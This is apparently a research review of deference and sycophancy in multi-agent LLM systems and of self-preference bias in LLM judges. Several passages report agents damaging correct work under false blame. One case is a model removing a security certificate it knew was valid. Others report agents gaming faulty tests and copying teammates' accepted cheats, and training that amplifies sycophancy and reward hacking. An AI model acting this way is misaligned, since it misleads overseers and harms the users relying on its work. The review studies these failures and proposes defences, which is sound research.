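A subagent that can test its own work should also have some protection against a mistaken rejection, because it can confirm that nothing is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes such a case with coding agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers rejected correct submissions at random, which sent the agents to repair code that already worked. About 98% of these repairs left the code passing. The harm adds up over a long project, but rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two percentage points.

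Agents do much worse when they can't check whether a criticism is right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but someone blames the agent for a later problem. The agent has records that support its work, but the evidence that would clear it is in a system it can't access. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. Across 14 models, agents accepted the blame in 4% to 69% of runs and damaged the work in 12.5% to 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of one of the models that did so well at avoiding needless code repairs, damaged it in 48%.

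In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate for an error. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the current one would cut off the site's encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised this and removed the certificate anyway, while three other models kept it and asked the provider to check. This is deference in the strict sense, because the agent had found evidence against the accusation before acting on it. A large share of the damage done by stronger models followed this pattern, while weaker models more often accepted the accusation before acting.

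The accuser's status seems to matter. Of the five kinds of pressure that Mao and colleagues tried, which included urgency and supposed evidence, authority did the most harm. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) supports this with a simpler experiment. Three small models answered medical questions with hints pointing to wrong answers, and they yielded more when the hint came from someone with more apparent expertise. Neither experiment tests an orchestrator and its subagent, but an orchestrator that rejects work is both an accuser and an authority.

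Every accusation in Mao and colleagues' benchmark is false, so an agent could score perfectly by ignoring them all. Real managers are often right, and a subagent that can't check a complaint may be sensible to give it some weight. The benchmark doesn't measure the useful skill of telling good complaints from bad ones.

Still, Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by telling agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that could be checked in the workspace. For two models tested across four agent programs, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. A developer could add the same rule to a subagent's standing instructions, where the orchestrator's brief wouldn't replace it. The subagent would then also resist some justified complaints that come without evidence.

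### Orchestrators that workers can't see

Hiding the orchestrator might reduce deference if authority encourages it, but Fukui (2026) argues in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* that hiding the orchestrator is dangerous. The experiment consisted of 365 runs with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, which had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The groups faced escalating threats in a fictional communal home in one part of the experiment and reviewed a software specification in the other.

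Fukui reports much more "dissociation" in groups with a hidden orchestrator than in those with a visible leader. The measure adds the share of private writing to a count of protective words and subtracts a count of sexual words, so a high score need not mean a disturbed mind. The largest effect was that hidden orchestrators put 44% of their actions into private writing, compared with 11% for their workers. This may be because the orchestrators were told that group members were unaware of them and could not directly see their statements, which gave them less reason to speak in public.

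Workers under a hidden orchestrator also wrote privately more often than members of leaderless groups (11% against 6%). This result is more interesting because both sets of agents had the same instructions and believed they were among equals. However, the hidden orchestrator interrupted its workers with edited summaries labelled as policy updates, which the leaderless groups didn't receive, and these interruptions could explain the difference.

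The software review can't show whether hiding the orchestrator affected the work. A keyword search indicated that groups of every kind found at least one planted error in every run. But all 60 reviews of error-free documents also matched the keywords, so the search was poorly suited to detecting a decline. Fukui also collected the data on the communal home before registering the study, although the hypotheses came before the analysis.

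The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that one model divides its writing between public and private differently depending on its role. It provides little evidence about deference, because the orchestrator edited messages at set points and never briefed anyone, and no worker had to choose between an instruction and its own evidence.

### Briefs with a false premise

The cargo-bike subagent faces that choice when its brief is to explain growth that didn't happen. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) shows that orchestrators write such briefs even when no one plants the mistake. The study tested four models on simple facts, such as the release years of books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web; in another, an orchestrator had to delegate each item to an executor, a subagent with the same model and search tool.

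The two arrangements were equally accurate, at 77%, on older facts that the models might have learned in training. On facts too recent for the training data, the single agent got 75% right and the delegating system 66%. The researchers trace part of the loss to the briefs, in which orchestrators often added details that the user hadn't given, such as the author of a work or whether it was a book or a film. When GPT-5 had to delegate a question about a recent book and specified the type of work, it was right only 6% of the time.

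The single agent also made wrong guesses in its searches, but it saw the results itself and still knew what the user had asked, while an executor knows only the brief. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of a song with the same title, and the executor correctly answered 2015. The song exists and the executor had no reason to doubt the request, so this isn't deference.

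A second case is closer to deference. GPT-5, the orchestrator, requested the release year of "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The book appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as the answer. Even here, the executor may have been following the literal wording of the request. A good subagent would have reported that it could find a novel but no film and left the orchestrator to decide.

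The orchestrator couldn't have noticed the problem by reading the search results, because executors returned only their final answers. When a subagent silently adapts to a false premise, the evidence against that premise is lost when the subagent's context is discarded. The researchers tried telling executors to report failed searches and page visits, but this brought only limited gains. A blocked web page is also easier to report than a mistaken question, because the agent has to notice the mistake in the question before it can report it.

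In their main results, Stojanovska and colleagues count the mistaken details in the briefs, not the subagents' responses to them, so they don't report how often subagents follow, question or correct a false premise. GPT-5 still got 60% of the recent books right when it had to delegate, compared with 91% when it searched directly, so many briefs either contained no harmful mistake or left room to recover from one.

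Planting mistakes in an agent's instructions makes its response to them easier to measure. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes tasks whose instructions contain a reasonable but wrong explanation of a problem, and examines whether the agent abandons it after seeing contrary evidence. The idea came from software bug reports, where people often add their own theory of the cause. The paper reports that these theories frequently misled agents. The mistaken instructions in these tasks come from a user, and a subagent might treat an orchestrator's theory differently.

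Ignored evidence also appears in records of longer projects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs. In a common pattern, one agent forms a wrong belief and sends it to another, which acts on it. In 90% of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. This figure can't be applied to all runs, because the sample included only failures and so left out any runs in which a subagent spoke up and saved the project.

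An orchestrator can still reject what a subagent reports. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, an executor correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator remembered the date as 2022 and decided that "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators disputed only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, though they requested a second attempt for 6% to 9%. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) discusses the risk that some agents in charge may accept too much from the agents they direct. At least for simple facts, then, a subagent can usually report what it found without being overruled.

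## Can training on an orchestrator's scores teach deference?

The Writer in the Leiden experiment hedged under its manager's authority, but its weights stayed the same, so a new conversation would have started from the same point. Training changes the weights, so its effects can last longer. An orchestrator's scores could reward agreement, as pay does in Prendergast's model of yes-men. If developers train a subagent on such scores, it could learn to defer in every later conversation, even when nobody is scoring it.

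### How scores become habits

In reinforcement learning, the subagent writes several answers to the same brief and an evaluator scores each one. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, works this way. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the foundation of later methods. REINFORCE also subtracts a baseline from each score, so an answer becomes more likely only if it scores above the baseline. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses the average score of all the answers to the same problem as the baseline.

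Suppose the cargo-bike subagent finds twice that sales fell and writes a report each time. One report corrects the brief's claim that sales grew and earns 8 for quality. The other explains the supposed growth and earns 6 for quality, but the orchestrator adds 3 because it agrees with the brief. The rewards are 8 and 9, with an average of 8.5, so the update makes the subagent more likely to follow the brief and less likely to correct it, even though the orchestrator scored the correction higher for quality.

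Training reinforces deference whenever the bonus for agreement exceeds the quality lost by deferring. Here the bonus is 3 and the loss is 2. With a bonus of 1, following would earn 7 and the update would favour correcting. A rubric criterion for how well the report explains the growth has the same effect as an explicit bonus, and an orchestrator that believes sales rose may also mark down the correction as an error.

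Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out where many such updates lead in an idealised case, where training pursues reward but also penalises moving far from the starting model:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the training. If following a false premise earns one point more than correcting it, training multiplies the odds of following by e^β. The table applies this to a subagent that initially follows 20% of false premises.

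| Training strength (β) | Share following, bonus of 3 | Share following, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The same training can therefore teach deference or remove it, depending on what the bonus rewards. It can teach deference only if the subagent already sometimes follows false premises, because otherwise the subagent would never produce the answer that earns the bonus.

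Average scores can give the wrong prediction when training is strong. Suppose correcting always earns 8, while following usually earns 6 but earns 10 one time in ten, when the subagent produces an especially convincing story about growth, for an average of 6.4. By the same formula, training at strength 1 lowers the share of following from 20% to 18%, but training at strength 2 raises it to 58%, because stronger training gives the rare 10s much more weight.

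### Evidence from training on approval

The best evidence that training on approval has this effect comes from chatbots. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts their choices, and train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants were all sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with users even when the users were wrong. They also found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts. The problem persisted in later models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) includes the case of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering.

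Shapira and colleagues tested the link between scores and behaviour more directly. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

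The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy when the reward favoured agreement and reduced it when the reward favoured correction. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before. The 30% to 40% figure comes from answers that the model wrote to order, so it indicates how often scores rank the worse answer higher, not how often a trained model will defer.

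Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person probably believes what the prompt implies. They don't test this conjecture, but an orchestrator that scores replies to its own brief is in the same position.

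They also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. In the cargo-bike example, that penalty is one point, which would bring both rewards to 8 and leave the subagent following 20% of false premises, as it did before. But the penalty should apply only when the premise is false, and an orchestrator that could identify its false premises would presumably have left them out of the brief.

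Language-model judges make errors that a model can learn to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, with training on a stronger one, which agreed 92% of the time. When the weak judge was used, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the gap between the judge's scores and the panel's was smaller but still present.

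The evaluator's error rate at the start may decide whether training helps. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training raised acceptance but lowered correctness when half the answers accepted at the start were wrong, and raised both when a tenth were wrong. A low overall error rate can hide this risk, because training compares answers to the same brief. In the earlier example, only nine of the 99 reports accepted by the evaluator that shares the orchestrator's beliefs are bad, but those nine are all the reports it accepts on the ten briefs with false assumptions. The scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same record of acceptances could occur whether correctness was rising or falling.

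### What supplies the reward in current systems

Developers of multi-agent systems mostly don't train subagents on an orchestrator's scores. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards in 84 works into eight families, and none of them is the orchestrator's opinion of its subagents' work. The closest is a score from a language-model judge or a debate. The most common arrangement, which also takes the least compute, is to train only the orchestrator and leave the subagents' weights unchanged.

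Moonshot's system is the clearest public example. Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents, and its orchestrator trains on this reward:

$$R = T + aP + bF$$

Here T measures the result of the whole task, P rewards the orchestrator for running subagents in parallel, and F rewards it for getting assigned subtasks finished. According to Kimi, F discourages the orchestrator from creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. The multipliers a and b fall to zero during training, leaving only T. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the subagents stay frozen partly because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did well. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes the same approach for the next version, with only the orchestrator trained and the subagents frozen.

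A frozen subagent can still be deferential because of the general training it received before it was frozen. *Kimi K2.5* describes rewards based on fixed rules for tasks with checkable solutions. For more open-ended work, Moonshot uses language models to score answers on qualities such as helpfulness and "strict instruction following". A judge that rewards strictness may not distinguish following an instruction from accepting a false belief contained in it. Moonshot uses several rubrics to make the scores harder to exploit, which may help if some of the rubrics reward accuracy.

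A learned reward model can also score the orchestrator. *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of winning and losing examples from the intermediate products of agents' work, then fits a reward model to them without human labels. This method reduces the tokens needed for training by up to a factor of ten because the reward model scores the orchestration directly, without running the subagents. The scores therefore don't train subagents to please the orchestrator.

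Other recent designs vary the orchestrator's reward. *MAS-Gate* (2026) combines the correctness of the final answer with the measured impact of each step. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards performance, low cost and plans that are well formed and executable, but a plan to explain growth that never happened could still be well formed and executable. Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes an orchestrator that writes each worker's subtask and is trained only on the end result. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) trains the orchestrator on what subagents report, which reverses the usual direction of feedback and could in principle teach an orchestrator to write fewer false premises.

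The closest practice to training subagents on an orchestrator's judgement is training search subagents to serve a frozen main agent, which the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) covers. In one method, the subagent finds documents, the main agent uses them to answer a question, and the subagent earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The main agent affects the reward only through its answer, so its opinion of the documents doesn't count. A subagent that hid the fall in cargo-bike sales would usually earn nothing, because the main agent would answer incorrectly.

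| Work | What training changes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Orchestrator | Task result, with temporary rewards for parallel work and finished subtasks |
| Tsang and colleagues | Orchestrator | Reward model fitted to winning and losing examples |
| *MAS-Gate* | Orchestrator | Correct answer and measured impact of each step |
| *E³-Orch* | Orchestrator | Task performance, cost and validity of plans |
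| Sakana AI | Orchestrator | End result |
| *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* | Orchestrator | Feedback from subagents |
| Search subagents in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* | Subagent | Whether a frozen main agent answers correctly |

Rewarding correct answers gives subagents little reason to defer, but it requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for work like a report on the cargo-bike market. Training subagents on that kind of work requires a judge, and the orchestrator is a convenient choice because it already reads the reports. Using another copy of the same model as the judge instead might not help much. Zhang warns that a judge and a trained model from the same family can drift together until the reward is uninformative, and a judge's preference for its own output could also bias the scores.

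Freezing the subagents also isn't always possible. In one method that Zhang describes, the planner and the worker share weights, so any update to the orchestrator changes the subagent too. Another method trains both roles together and gives each branch roughly the reward for the whole task, adjusted by about 0.2 for scope. If that adjustment penalises work outside the assigned subtask, it might discourage a subagent from questioning its brief, though the whole task's result would still count for more.

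### Learning from accepted work without training

An orchestrator can favour deferential reports without any training by requesting several and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose again that each report has a 20% chance of following the false premise, and that following it scores 9 and correcting it scores 8. The orchestrator will keep a report that follows the premise whenever it receives one, and the chance of receiving at least one is 59% with four reports and 83% with eight.

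Agents can also pick up habits from one another's accepted work during a run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs and to report tasks they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong value.

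In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

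Vaid's results are indirect evidence about deference. The faulty test resembles a false premise in a brief, because in both cases an agent can either report the mistake or supply what the evaluator will accept. But the cheating agents broke a written instruction, while a deferential subagent follows one, and in most of the experiments the labels came from an automatic check, not from an orchestrator.

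Knowing the standard for acceptance was enough to make some agents cheat. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, though they had seen no other agent do so. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and received no such message. A brief that reveals how the orchestrator will score the work might similarly encourage a subagent to aim for the score.

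Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the workers who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them code that passes a test honest code can't pass. Removing rejected work from the shared record might therefore help, and Vaid proposes testing this in future work.

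The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but mostly ended with it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Fixed weights limit how far such a habit can persist, and training on accepted work would remove that limit. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour.

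*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased cheating in four open-weight models, and that other agents then picked it up from the trained agents' code, shared memory and written plans. A plan is much like a brief, so an orchestrator that learned a bad habit in training could pass it on to subagents whose weights developers had frozen. The cheating also biased task assignment towards the agents that cheated. An orchestrator that chooses subagents by their past scores might likewise give more work to the deferential ones.

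### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained subagents on their own orchestrator's scores and then measured deference. The evidence that such training would teach deference comes from chatbots trained on human approval and from models trained on imperfect judges.

An easy first step would be to measure the bonus for agreement before training anything. Researchers could plant false premises in an orchestrator's briefs and prepare two reports for each, one that corrects the premise and one that follows it. The orchestrator would score both without being told about the planted mistakes. If the reports that follow the premise score higher on average, light training should increase deference, and the spread of the scores would help predict the effect of heavier training.

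The full experiment would use four identical copies of one subagent. Three would be trained on the same briefs, some containing false premises that a search could disprove. The first would learn from the scores of the orchestrator that wrote the briefs, with its original conversation still in context. The second would learn from the same model's scores in a fresh conversation that doesn't identify the briefs' author. The third would learn from an answer key, and the fourth would get no further training. Comparing the first two copies would isolate the effect of having the briefs' author as evaluator.

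Researchers would then freeze all four copies and give them new briefs from a different orchestrator, telling them that nobody would score the results. They would mainly measure how often a subagent finds evidence against a false premise and follows the premise anyway. Some of the new briefs should have true premises, so that a subagent can't do well by contradicting everything. If the copy that was scored in training by the author of its briefs still defers more than the others, it has learned a lasting disposition to defer. If it defers more only when it expects its old orchestrator to score the work, it has learned to please a particular evaluator.

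## Do language-model judges favour their own output?

If the orchestrator and the cargo-bike subagent run on the same model, the orchestrator has to score prose much like its own. It might score the subagent's report too highly even if someone else had written the brief. This bias is called self-preference, and researchers have studied it far more than deference because developers often use language models to score other models' answers.

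### Separating bias from quality

An obvious test is to let a judge compare its own answers with another model's and count how often it picks its own. But a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines bias as the gap between how often a judge votes for its own answer and how often that answer deserves to win:

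$$\text{bias} = S - A = (1 - A) \times I - A \times (1 - L)$$

S is the judge's average probability of voting for its own answer, and A is the share of comparisons in which its answer is actually better. I is its average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the average when that answer is better.

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own reports with a rival's, and its own report is better in 70 cases. It picks its own report in 64 of those 70 cases and in 10 of the other 30. It has picked its own report 74 times instead of 70, so the bias is four percentage points. Those four points are ten undeserved wins minus six undeserved losses. Roytburg and colleagues focus on the undeserved wins, so they look at I, which is 10 out of 30, or 33%.

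Even the 33% doesn't show that authorship matters, because a model that did badly on these 30 tasks may also be bad at judging them, and so often pick the worse report no matter who wrote it. The researchers therefore replace the judge's report with one from another model that also lost to the rival. If the judge picks that report in 9 of the 30 cases, only one of the ten wins it wrongly gave itself comes from judging its own work.

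Every such test needs some standard of quality. Human ratings are the most direct, but they are expensive and people often disagree. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human labels for its 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $77.81 for scores from two language models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) relied on two human annotators, who agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. A program can check answers in mathematics and code more reliably. For open-ended work, researchers can match answers that neutral judges score about equally, though those judges may have biases of their own. Researchers can also compare the score an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the scores the same answer gets from other judges.

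Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges from four families of open models favour their own family's answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen judges seemed strongly biased (16 points) and Yi judges not at all. This comparison was misleading because it did not control for answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group while Yi's were the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges both showed a bias of 7.6 points.

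### Recognition and predictability

One early explanation was that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. Further training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

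Panickssery and colleagues checked that the training hadn't simply improved the summaries. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models followed the same trend. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. The judges were also inconsistent, with GPT-4 reversing its preference 25% of the time when the two summaries swapped places and Llama 2 reversing it 89% of the time.

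Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another explanation in 2024, that judges favour text they find predictable. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that language models rated predictable answers more highly than people did. A model writes by choosing words it considers likely, so it will usually find its own text predictable. It could prefer that text without recognising it as its own, and it could also prefer similar text from other models.

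Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable judges found answers from their own model family and from others. A judge typically gave each token in its own family's answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes that share of the bias, since shared training data could make an answer both easy to predict and appealing for other reasons. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. If predictability is the main cause, hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer won't remove the bias.

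### Rechecking the early findings

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with 16 models on nine datasets and applied their control to each. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge read another model's losing answer. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows their results averaged across judges, with each judge weighted equally.

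| Task | Number of judges | Votes for the judge's own worse answer | Difference from votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 2 | 48% | −21 points |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −3 points |
| Mathematics | 11 | 39% | +2 points |
| Code | 11 | 33% | +4 points |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | +5 points |
| Open-ended instructions | 8 | 38% | +7 points |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 11 | 49% | +7 points |
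| Truthfulness | 3 | 35% | +11 points |

On the news summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, acting as judges, each voted for their own losing summaries less often than for other models' losing summaries. This casts doubt on the original evidence that these models favour themselves, but not on the finding that training a model to recognise its own summaries strengthens its preference for them. A weakness of the new result is that another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries should lose.

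The excess also varied widely between models. On the multiple-choice questions, it was about 3 points for the smallest Qwen model tested and 19 for the largest, and it reached 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models did not always show more bias. Strong models rarely give losing answers, so some of these estimates rest on few cases; the largest Qwen model had only 20 losing answers in mathematics. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce the bias and made it worse in several Qwen models.

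Roytburg and colleagues use the most careful control described here, but most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. The studies of newer models control for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's ability to assess it.

### Newer models

Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality and agreed with this classification for 79.8% of pairs.

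Each model then judged its own answer against equally good ones. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference for its own answer only if it picked that answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, preferred its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The average bias across all 20 was less than two points. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge favours itself and would need to measure the particular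 model.

Capable judges were often biased for or against their own answers. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the quality gap was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, and four favoured others' answers by more than eight points.

Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove general tastes in style and length, though they intend it to. It counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for judges swayed by the order of the answers, but a judge that likes long answers will still seem to favour itself if it writes long ones, and to disfavour itself if it writes short ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score might mean only that it prefers a different style from the one it writes in.

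Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models when the judges picked a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that won on most criteria won overall. This method is easy to try because it changes only the prompt, although the judge has to write more.

Ansari and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found a more consistent bias. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

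Part of that gap arises because the judges rank the answers against each other. A judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place, so each answer also ranks lower when the other judges favour their own. If all eight judges were equally biased, a gap of 1.22 places would mean that each moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places. The bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it was about half as large when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

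Every judge ranks the same answers, so better writing can't explain this result. Some of it could arise because a model makes the same mistakes when it answers and when it judges. For example, a model that wrongly believes a drug is safe may recommend it in an answer and then approve the recommendation as a judge. This isn't favouritism towards its own work, because the model would make the same mistake when judging another model's answer that recommended the drug.

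*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can read images. The models captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored their own and one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions, all 12 models rated their own captions higher than the judges did on average. The gap ranged from 0.49 to 3.02 standard deviations when judges also had captions written by people for comparison. The gap measures how unusual a model's opinion of its own work is, not how many marks the model adds, so even a small bonus can produce a large figure if the other judges nearly agree.

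In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photograph, mistaking some wood for beehives and adding a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave the caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks. It may have favoured its own wording, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives again when it judged the caption.

### Related models

Developers often use a smaller, cheaper model from the orchestrator's family for the subagents. The orchestrator is then judging a related model's output, not strictly its own, but some of the same bias may remain.

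In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges never scored their own answers, but judges from all four model families still favoured answers from their own family. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 to 8.4 for Gemma 2 and averaged 6.7. At that average, a judge choosing between two equally good answers picks the one from its own family about 55% of the time. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for the human annotators' verdicts, so better answers probably don't explain it. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

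Koyama and colleagues found signs that four models built on Qwen favoured one another's output. The older image model LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training data or design. Having the same developer may therefore matter less than sharing components and data.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, even after accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

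*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did not consistently favour their own model family when judging explanations of how neural networks work. On one measure, the GPT judge gave GPT's descriptions an average of 0.48, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58. On the other measure, each judge scored its own family's work about 0.05 higher than the other judge did.

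Even a slight preference for models from its own family makes a judge's agreement with a related model weaker evidence than it seems. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating such agreement as independent verification.

### What authorship labels change

A judge might also respond to being told who wrote a text, regardless of the text itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task that removes each model's writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

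The ten models' selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier matched about half of them to the right model. But when the judges saw no labels, they showed no preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the predictability explanation, because a model's own choices should seem familiar to it. However, every judge read sentences from the same list in a shuffled order, so none of the wording was its own, and the result is compatible with a preference for predictable prose.

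The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and some of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, and it made no difference who had really chosen them.

Much of this gap came from judges marking work down when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges, while the "other" label lowered them by 0.28. The pattern varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 was more generous to work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 was harsher on work labelled as another model's.

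A second test used full research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

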